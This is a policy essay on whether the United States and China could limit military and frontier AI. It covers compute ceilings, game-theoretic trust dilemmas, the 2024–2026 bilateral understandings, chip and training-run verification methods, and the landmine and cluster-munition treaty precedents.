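To enforce the ceiling, governments would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a benchmark, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone cheating with an unmonitored cluster would make slow progress.

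The draft also restricts research, which even Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that pace, in just over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and limits on chips alone would be ineffective.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons why the United States and China should agree first. Most frontier development happens in the two countries. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. Together, the two governments could draw in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that stayed out. An agreement that only two parties can amend would also be quicker to update as the technology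 changes.

They do not think the United States and China would be enough on their own. They estimate that a US–China halt without global enforcement would last a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. Taiwan also needs special treatment, because it makes the chips but most governments do not recognise it as a state. They would model this on the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So even in this version of the argument, the US–China agreement comes first because it would bring in other countries, and it would fail without them.

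Ferguson thinks such schemes cannot work, because they need universal compliance and software is too easy to hide or falsify. The draft partly avoids the problem by counting chips, which are expensive, specialised and needed by the thousand. But the record on counting chips is poor. Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would at least promise to help find smuggled chips, but the scheme would depend on whether it kept that promise.

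The draft is limited evidence about military AI for two reasons. It would not restrict most of the systems that armed forces now use, because a drone's targeting software takes far less than 10²² FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues also write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. In their view, then, leaders would agree to the treaty once they were alarmed enough.

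### When racing defeats its own purpose

If the matrix were right about superintelligence, a government frightened of it would still do better by racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the matrix is wrong. They reason from the assumptions of those who advocate a race, which are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

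On those assumptions, a state that sees its rival about to succeed has a strong reason to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. The leader could avoid this if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project of that scale is almost impossible to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to be careful. Good security does not help much either, because preventing spies from stealing the model protects the lead but leaves the rival with force as its only way to stop the leader.

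A state that avoided war would then have to control the AI system it had built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that owned it. It would also have to improve very quickly to stay ahead of other AI systems, which would leave little time to make it safe. Even if the state kept control of the system, the few people who directed it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that, although protecting democracy is the usual reason given for racing.

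All of this lowers the payoff from racing alone. In the matrix above, change that 5 to a 2 and leave everything else as it was:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States now gets a payoff of 3 from restraint and 2 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. Each government wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

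If p is the probability that the other side will restrain itself, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. Katzke and Futerman's example has a much larger reward for joint restraint, 10 instead of 3, and there p need only exceed one ninth. That is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. In the original matrix, no value of p makes restraint the better choice.

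How dangerous a race must be for the 5 to fall below 3 depends on how much a government fears catastrophe and values dominance. Suppose racing alone carries a probability q of catastrophe, and a government thinks catastrophe exactly as bad as being at its rival's mercy, which scores 0. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − q), which is below 3 if q is above 40%. If the government scores catastrophe at −20, because it thinks extinction is worse than defeat, q only has to be above 8%. An even smaller risk may be enough for a government that wants only safety, since it values dominating its rival little more than living securely beside it. Katzke and Futerman assume governments of this kind. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake will have payoffs closer to those in the original matrix.

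Even a cautious government may race if it expects the other to. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision without changing anyone's values.

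Katzke and Futerman limit this argument to superintelligence. Like Vaynman and Volpe, they doubt that arms control can work for AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are so entangled. Having better targeting software than its rivals does not expose a country to a comparable risk of destroying itself, so the prisoner's dilemma may still describe competition over drones and decision support.

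The trust dilemma also requires both governments to see the danger. If Beijing scores racing alone at 2 but Washington still scores it at 5, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race as well. The congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 evidently scored racing alone at 5. As long as either government agrees with that score, it may have to be persuaded that victory would be dangerous before the two can negotiate terms.

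## What the two governments have agreed, and whether more would be enough

The United States and China have reached three understandings on AI since 2024 without either government having to believe that winning an AI race would be dangerous. The understandings don't limit any weapons, chips or models, but they are still the best evidence of how far the two governments are willing to go, and a larger agreement would probably have to start from them.

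### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government put the commitment into its own summary of the meeting, but there was no treaty. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes this as an agreement that the two leaders signed, which makes it sound more formal than it was.

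Beijing conceded more than Washington. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge in 2022, and American officials then pressed China and Russia to match it. Neither Washington nor Beijing announced any change to its nuclear forces after Lima, and Biden left office two months later.

The two governments gave up little by making the pledge, because few leaders want software to decide whether to launch. Outsiders cannot check compliance, since launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The pledge also covers only the final decision to launch. If an AI system falsely warned of incoming missiles, a president might have ten minutes to respond, and a launch the president ordered would still comply with the pledge.

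### A dialogue and a hotline

The two governments took almost two years to reach their next understanding. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the September talks would be the first on AI between the two governments since Trump returned to office.

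Xi made a state visit to Washington that month, and each government published a list of the results. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents.

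The lists differ slightly on what to call the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and has no item on terminology.

The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list is more specific and includes a memorandum of understanding that the armed forces are to conclude as soon as possible. This may be the most useful item on either list for military AI, because if an American and a Chinese drone collide over the South China Sea, officers on both sides will need to find out quickly whether anyone ordered it.

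The AI channel is vaguer. Before the visit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline like this can help in a crisis if both governments want to use it, but it does not oblige either of them to answer.

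American officials avoided presenting any of this as a limit on AI. On the day of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets as continued opposition to guardrails. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the channel, described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command of the technology. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

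### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

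AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a much more striking account that Bessent gave on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents want a human to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and do not want SI to be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

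Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. Neither government has published a text, whereas in 2024 both published the same commitment. Xi's sentence about human control is poor evidence for Bessent's version, because Xi had said almost the same thing at the White House in September, when nobody reported a military agreement. Xi may have agreed in private and left the announcement to the Americans. Or Bessent may have turned a general phrase into a military commitment, much as the White House had announced a shared vocabulary that was not on the Chinese list.

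Even if Bessent's account is accurate, what the agreement requires depends on which of his sentences is taken as the rule. If humans must take part in every military decision, a warship could not leave its missile defences in automatic mode. If a human must be involved only in launching a major operation, a commander could release a thousand drones to find their own targets and still comply.

Requiring human involvement is also a weak safeguard. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, most of them children. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that traced the likely cause to old data in the Maven targeting system, which still listed the building as part of a military compound. The people in that chain of decisions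 deferred to the software, so a rule that only required their presence would not have changed the outcome.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xinhua's account does not mention the session of the AI dialogue due that month. Trump and Xi will have another chance to put something in writing at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet in mid-December.

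So far, the understandings have not changed either government's behaviour. Neither has announced that it will forgo a weapon or spend less because of them, and Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". But this is weak evidence about what a stronger agreement could achieve, because nobody has tried one.

### What inspectors could check

A stronger agreement would need inspections, since neither government would accept burdensome limits without being able to verify the other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out how the United States and China could check each other's AI development. They assume that a state with ample resources will try to cheat, and that leaders want an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in.

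The first step is to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a determined government could hide a building. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This needs no new technology, so governments could begin as soon as they agreed on access.

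A less intrusive method would have each chip report its own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after t seconds shows that the chip's distance from the server, d, is at most

d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away but cannot make itself seem nearer, so replies to several servers narrow down where it is. The weak point is the key. Someone who extracts it can leave another device near the server to answer while the chip itself is on a different continent.

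The next step is to show that the chips are not training a model above an agreed size. One method resembles a financial audit. The data centre keeps a log of every job, inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and they add up the chip time that remains unexplained. If a data centre has N chips that each perform r operations a second over a period T, inspectors can rule out a hidden training run of size C when the unexplained share of chip time, u, is small enough:

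u < C / (N × r × T)

A data centre with 5,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.6% of the chips' time. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, they could leave more than 60% unaccounted for. A high ceiling is therefore far easier to verify than a low one, but it permits more capable models every year as algorithms improve.

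Splitting a run across several sites makes the audit harder. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ split equally among twenty such data centres, inspectors would need each one to account for all but 0.03% of its time. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres. They also say that building computers both governments trust with their secret code is a "tall order".

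They are more hopeful about a cruder method that requires no access to code. While chips train a model together, they must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model that each chip calculates from its share of the data. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one uncompressed set of corrections takes up about 200 gigabytes, while a page of text written by the finished model takes up a few kilobytes. Engineers could therefore connect chips in groups of, say, 128 and limit how fast each group can exchange data with the outside world. The chips could still answer users' questions but would be nearly useless for a large training run spread across many groups. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and equipment.

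Another option is a tamper-proof processor next to each chip that records what the chip does or controls which other chips it can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of their other methods would need years of research. Overall, they judge that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, if governments make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

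None of this would show how a drone chooses its targets. Suppose the two governments banned drones that select people to attack. Inspectors could count the airframes, but they would also have to read the software, which would teach a potential enemy how to fool it. If the owner allowed that, the inspectors would still have to confirm that every drone carried the version they had read. A digital fingerprint of the code could confirm this on the day of the visit, but a technician with a laptop could install a different version that night. Some weapons would not need new software, because their crews can already switch between a supervised mode and an automatic one.

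The people under attack could learn a little more during fighting. If a drone keeps chasing a moving truck after jamming has cut every radio link, software must be steering it. But they still could not tell whether an operator had chosen the truck before the link failed.

| What the agreement limits | How inspectors could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of AI chips | Site visits, cameras, signals from the chips | Smuggle chips or extract their keys |
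| Large training runs | Audits of chip time, restricted links between chips | Split a run among undeclared sites |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Counts of airframes, readings of the code | Change the software after the visit |
| Human control of decisions | Interviews, whistleblowers, written records | Have people approve whatever the software proposes |

The two governments' promises so far all concern the bottom row, where checks are weakest. Neither government has offered to limit its chips or training runs, where inspectors would have the best chance of detecting violations. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings may have been possible precisely because nobody can verify them. They require no inspectors, and nobody could prove that either government had cheated.

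### How often states have accepted inspections

Most arms-control agreements have not had strong verification either. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021, listed in an Uppsala University database, by their level of oversight. Treaties at the highest level give an independent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the right to check compliance itself. Those at the next level have states report on themselves, and those below that only let parties raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40% of the treaties (about 50), has no oversight.

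New agreements with independent inspection also became rare after the 1990s. Wan and colleagues count 17 in that decade, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, capped American and Russian nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues fear that military AI will end up like biological weapons, for which major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001 and states still report on themselves voluntarily.

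The study came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are rough. It gives each agreement the same weight, however many weapons the agreement covers. Its figure of zero for the 2000s also depends on how agreements are classified, since five Central Asian states set up a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 2006 and accepted IAEA inspections as part of it. Still, it is hard to dispute that governments have found it much easier to promise restraint than to let foreigners check it, especially in the past 25 years.

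A treaty can work without inspectors. In the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, the United States and Britain limited their warships on the Great Lakes. The agreement never had inspectors but remains in force. Each side could see the other's ships, and neither gained much by building more. With military AI, neither side can see what the other has built, and if the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, each side also gains by building more.

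Wan and colleagues give two explanations for the years when verification flourished, and they are hard to reconcile. The first is that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are very vulnerable. The second is that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. The second seems more useful for AI because it does not depend on Washington and Beijing trusting each other first. But both would have to think that a hidden training run or weapon could ruin them, and the American government, at least, does not appear to believe this.

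The United States and China have never had a bilateral arms-control treaty with inspections, whereas Washington and Moscow had decades of practice with them. Both countries admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither objects to inspection on principle. But chemical inspectors look for substances that a laboratory can identify, and the chemical industry helped design the procedures that protect its trade secrets. AI companies would have to accept comparable procedures for code and data worth many billions of dollars.

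### Whether China would cheat

Some American analysts think the details of inspection don't matter, because they expect China to cheat on any agreement it signs. The National Institute for Public Policy bases its case on a legal asymmetry between the two countries. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that China is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it secretly sped up. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and to Soviet conduct in the Cold War.

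They also argue that verification is "almost impossible" against a hostile regime, in a section they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. Their example is a general-purpose model that can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. That is a good argument against trying to verify how someone uses a model, but it does not apply to limits on how a government may train one, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks.

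Scher and Thiergart start from the same suspicion and reach a different conclusion. If a government intends to cheat, that is a reason to inspect it, and a camera in a Chinese data centre works regardless of whether Chinese courts enforce treaties. Nor would the inspectors have to catch everything. Return to the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, and suppose that inspectors have the same chance, p, of discovering a violation each year. With the same payoffs, and δ again the weight that a government gives next year's payoff, honesty pays if

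p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

Inspectors would need only about an 11% chance of catching the violation each year (p) to deter a patient government, with δ at 0.9. For a less patient government, with δ at 0.7, they would need a 43% chance.

The formula also supports part of the sceptics' case. Each government's temptation to cheat depends on the other's chance of catching it, and those chances are unequal. American employees and journalists would probably expose a large secret programme sooner or later, while Chinese ones would risk prison for doing so. If Beijing had a 50% chance of catching American cheating each year, Washington had a 5% chance of catching Chinese cheating, and both governments were equally patient, with δ at 0.9, the United States would comply and China would not.

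This version of the objection is better than the one about law, which overstates what American courts can do. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty does not automatically bind American courts as domestic law. A statute carrying out an AI treaty could bind private laboratories effectively, but few people would be in a position to sue the Pentagon over secret targeting software. For military systems, American compliance would depend mainly on the president's orders and on leaks.

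Versailles had a different weakness, which was a lack of will to enforce it. Dodge and Hochberg write that other governments knew about Germany's violations and did nothing. In the model, a government that cheats unpunished keeps getting 5 points a year instead of 3, so no amount of inspection can make honesty the better choice. An agreement on AI would therefore need a response to cheating that both governments believed would be carried out. The obvious response is to resume the race, which is more believable than most sanctions because each government would want to do it anyway.

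Dodge and Hochberg's alternative has its own verification problem. They would deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and remote access to data centres, and they concede that enforcement today is too lax to stop smuggling. If customs officers can track chips well enough to make that policy work, inspectors with a right of entry could probably track them too. Export controls do not need Beijing's consent, but they give Beijing no reason to restrain itself with the chips it already has or makes.

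Scher and Thiergart show that a Chinese intention to cheat would not by itself make limits on training worthless, but neither they nor anyone else has shown that China would accept the inspections they describe. The sceptics have a stronger case against limits on fielded weapons, because inspectors would have little chance of discovering a violation, and that chance may be below 11%.

### What two signatures would leave out

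If the two governments overcame all this and signed an agreement with inspections, it would reduce the danger specific to them, which is that a clash between their forces near Taiwan or in the South China Sea escalates because of something a machine did. A bilateral agreement may be nearly enough for that purpose, along with the crisis memorandum their armed forces are already negotiating. The two countries could also limit frontier models for a few years before other developers caught up.

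Countries other than the US and China also export military drones. Türkiye has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries, and Iran supplied Russia with the Shahed attack drone, which Russia now builds itself. A ban that covered only American and Chinese forces would not restrict any of these sellers, and they might gain customers who could no longer buy the most autonomous models from the US or China. Targeting software is not an obstacle for these sellers because it can run on a cheap chip.

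China's influence over this trade extends beyond its own armed forces' drones because Chinese factories supply many of the motors, batteries and flight controllers in small drones, including those that Russia and Ukraine use against each other. An agreement that covered exports of parts as well as each side's own weapons could have effects well beyond the two countries. But China would give up sales and influence, and customs officers could not easily tell a motor meant for a crop sprayer from one meant for a weapon.

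Russia is the most serious omission from a US–China agreement. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and no longer has to admit American inspectors under New START. It was not part of the Lima understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union built the "dead hand", a semi-automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike. It has more recent experience of drone warfare than the United States or China, and it opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons at the UN.

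Russia's absence from a US–China agreement would also put the agreement under pressure. The United States does not keep separate drones for China and Russia, so a limit it accepted for the Pacific would also apply to its forces in Europe. Something similar happened with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to give up a class of land-based missiles. The Trump administration left the treaty in 2019, mainly because of Russian violations, but Trump had also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build the missiles it banned.

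The London Naval Treaty of 1930 dealt with this problem. It limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, while France and Italy stayed out of that part of the treaty. An "escalator clause" let any of the three build more if new ships built by a country outside those limits threatened its security. A similar clause for drones might persuade the United States and China to sign without Russia, but it would also let Russia undo the limits by building enough drones.

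## The argument for third-party states and the landmine precedent

A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out Russia, the drone exporters and most of the world's armed forces. Some analysts would therefore start with the countries outside the deal. Their argument has three premises:

1. The superpowers will not bind themselves soon.
2. Third-party states have a motive to write rules and the numbers to do it.
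3. Rules written without the superpowers still change what the superpowers do.

The first premise is a forecast, and the record so far supports it. Even Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty depends on the US and Chinese governments, thought in 2025 that neither was worried enough to sign. A bad enough accident could change that quickly, so the forecast is reliable for only a year or two.

The 164 states that backed the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025 would also be more than enough for a treaty conference. But it is harder to infer their motives from a vote that committed them to nothing, and only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 REAIM summit signed its non-binding declaration. Still, many governments have a clear interest in rules because they are more likely to face advanced autonomous weapons than to own them.

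Most of the disagreement is about whether such rules affect the superpowers. If they don't, the rules will still restrain the countries that sign them, but the United States and China will go on competing. Supporters usually cite the Ottawa convention on landmines (1997) and the Oslo convention on cluster munitions (2008), which middle powers wrote against the wishes of the great powers.

### Who makes the argument

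Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, accepts that the superpowers are in a prisoner's dilemma over military AI and concludes that other countries must therefore act. Capri, who teaches business at the National University of Singapore, proposes a coalition of European countries with Australia, Canada and Japan. They would build a jointly funded body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and agree on shared methods for testing AI. They would also deal directly with American AI companies, since much of their infrastructure runs on those companies' products. Capri still wants the superpowers to join eventually and urges middle powers to keep trying to "pull them in".

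His examples are weaker than his argument, because in none of them did middle powers restrain a superpower's armed forces. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which he cites as the first binding treaty in the field, excludes national defence. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is voluntary, and both superpowers signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. A coalition that depends on American software is also awkwardly placed to tell the Pentagon how to use that software.

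Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, disputes the view of AI as a contest between two countries. Turbov's team at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies that include the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. They found that institutions had similar goals but different methods, although the prevailing story had led them to expect a split along geopolitical lines. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who must authorise decisions made with AI, while ASEAN would require that people be told when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov calls this functional equivalence, and argues that governments can work with each other's rules without waiting for "grand bargains".

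Turbov expects this convergence to outlast changes of government because it grew out of shared problems, without negotiation. But most of the shared goals are civilian, such as data protection, health and retraining workers, and restraint in those fields does not expose a country to attack. Policy documents are also weak evidence of what armed forces do. NATO has a review board to put its AI principles into practice, but Turbov does not name a weapon that a member has given up because of it.

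*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), also from the Bennett School, proposes small coalitions that would rely more on bargaining power than on shared rules. Each member would control something the AI industry needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Members could use that control to apply economic pressure, which can work even if nobody feels bound by a norm.

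Wan and colleagues' version of the argument relies most on the two treaties. They propose that willing states stop waiting for consensus in the CCW and write their own treaty on autonomous weapons. They admit that it would not bind the largest military powers at first, but they expect its standards to spread, as they think happened with cluster munitions.

### How negotiators got around the veto

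An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, whether that person is a soldier or a child. In the mid-1990s governments had two places to negotiate about mines, and both required consensus, so a single objection could stop a ban. One was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose review conference of May 1996 made only technical changes to its existing rules. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) points out that the United States, Britain and France preferred the other, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

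In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting other governments to return in December 1997 to sign a landmine treaty they had yet to negotiate. Governments had to endorse the goal of a total ban to take full part in the final talks, held in Oslo in September 1997, and the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other delegations refused, the Americans withdrew, and 122 states signed the treaty in December.

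Campaigners did much of the work that led to the landmine treaty. Groups in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) gathered evidence in Cambodia that most victims were civilians, and they commented on drafts of the treaty as governments wrote them. In France, Handicap International stirred up enough public anger that the French government gave up on the Conference on Disarmament and joined the Canadian process. The campaign also attacked the military case for mines. In April 1996, 15 retired American commanders called for a ban in an open letter in the *New York Times*. One of them was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War.

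Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. When CCW members failed to agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. Wan and colleagues identify four ways this process differed from the CCW: states committed to a goal before they negotiated, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaigners. The states agreed on a treaty text in May 2008. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, the treaty bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of the weapons, and gives each party eight years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its land.

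This method prevents a veto by letting the states most likely to use one stay out. The negotiators could write total bans because the United States, Russia and China did not have to accept them. Anyone who copies the method should therefore expect a strong treaty without the great powers.

The CCW still contributed to the landmine ban. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* points out that a weaker agreement preceded each of the six treaties it examined. For landmines, that agreement was the CCW's 1980 protocol, which restricted mines without banning them and helped persuade campaigners that only a ban would be enough.

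### What changed among the parties

Campaigners compile the standard figures on landmines and cluster munitions. Those below come from Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual survey; ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which reports on the next edition; and Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), which summarises the equivalent survey for cluster munitions.

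| | Landmines (Ottawa) | Cluster munitions (Oslo) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1999 | 2010 |
| Parties in 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that parties have destroyed | over 55 million mines | about 1.5 million munitions, containing 179 million small bombs |
| Countries that make the weapon or have not ruled it out | 12 | 18 |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including those from other unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |
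| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |

The destroyed stocks are the clearest success, because armies had paid for these weapons and could otherwise have used them. But the totals leave out the largest stockpiles. Russia, which joined neither treaty, is thought to have about 26 million antipersonnel mines.

Production has fallen too. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor now lists 12 that make them or have not ruled out making them, and only four of those (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be producing or developing them. China is on the list but is not known to be making any. At least 15 countries once supplied more than 50 types of cluster munitions to at least 60 others. No party to the cluster munitions treaty is known to have supplied any since 2010, except for purposes the treaty allows, such as training.

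The parties to the Oslo convention have also kept their promise not to use the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. They have done so without inspectors, and only about half regularly file the annual reports they owe. Compliance with the Ottawa convention is less consistent. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stocks by more than 15 years, and in July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border, which Cambodia denies.

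Casualty figures are harder to interpret. Recorded casualties from mines and other unexploded ordnance fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,400 in 2013, partly because wars in Angola, Bosnia and elsewhere had ended and deminers were clearing the land. The number has since doubled. It rose by 10% in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), mostly because of Syria, where refugees are returning to mined land after the civil war. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had the most casualties of any country for the third year in a row.

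Armed groups that sign no treaties are responsible for most improvised mines, which caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. But casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, which a treaty between governments should affect most, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. Ukraine had 87% of the cluster munition casualties recorded in 2025, and neither Ukraine nor Russia has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

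Many members probably gave up these weapons because they did not need them, and the treaties merely recorded this. Britain was an exception. Its army had fired cluster shells in Iraq in 2003 and its defence ministry wanted to keep some types, but Gordon Brown, then prime minister, gave them all up during the final week of negotiations in 2008. Britain and France also had nuclear weapons and vetoes in the UN Security Council when they signed the Ottawa convention, so a process led by middle powers can win over important military states. But nearly 30 years after that convention, none of the three great powers has joined either treaty.

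### How a ban can affect countries outside it

Since the superpowers have not joined, any effect on them must be indirect. The first such effect supporters usually cite is stigma. Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) credits the Oslo convention with "a powerful norm", and UN votes offer some support for this. In December 2025, 138 states backed the annual resolution supporting the convention, including 25 that were not parties. The treaty's own background paper, Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), counts 20 non-parties that have voted for the resolution every year since 2021.

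American policy on landmines is a better test, because it concerns what a superpower did with its own weapons. The United States has not used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting them in 1992 and has not made any since 1997. In 2014 Barack Obama banned their use everywhere except the Korean peninsula, so the United States followed most of the treaty's rules without signing it.

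The treaty did not cause all of this. The halt to exports came five years before the treaty existed, so the early campaign against mines, and senators who agreed with it, must have brought it about. Obama's policy is easier to trace to the treaty, since he said when announcing it that he hoped eventually to join. But it was only a policy, and Donald Trump cancelled it in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

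States can also put pressure on weapons makers through investment. Belgium and the Netherlands, both parties to the Oslo convention, restrict investment in companies that make cluster munitions. Norway's state pension fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering over landmines in 2002, and later excluded Textron, an American company that made cluster bombs. In 2015 the Singaporean company announced that it no longer made either weapon. Singapore has joined neither treaty and still does not rule out making these weapons, so in this case pressure on a company achieved what diplomacy with its government had not.

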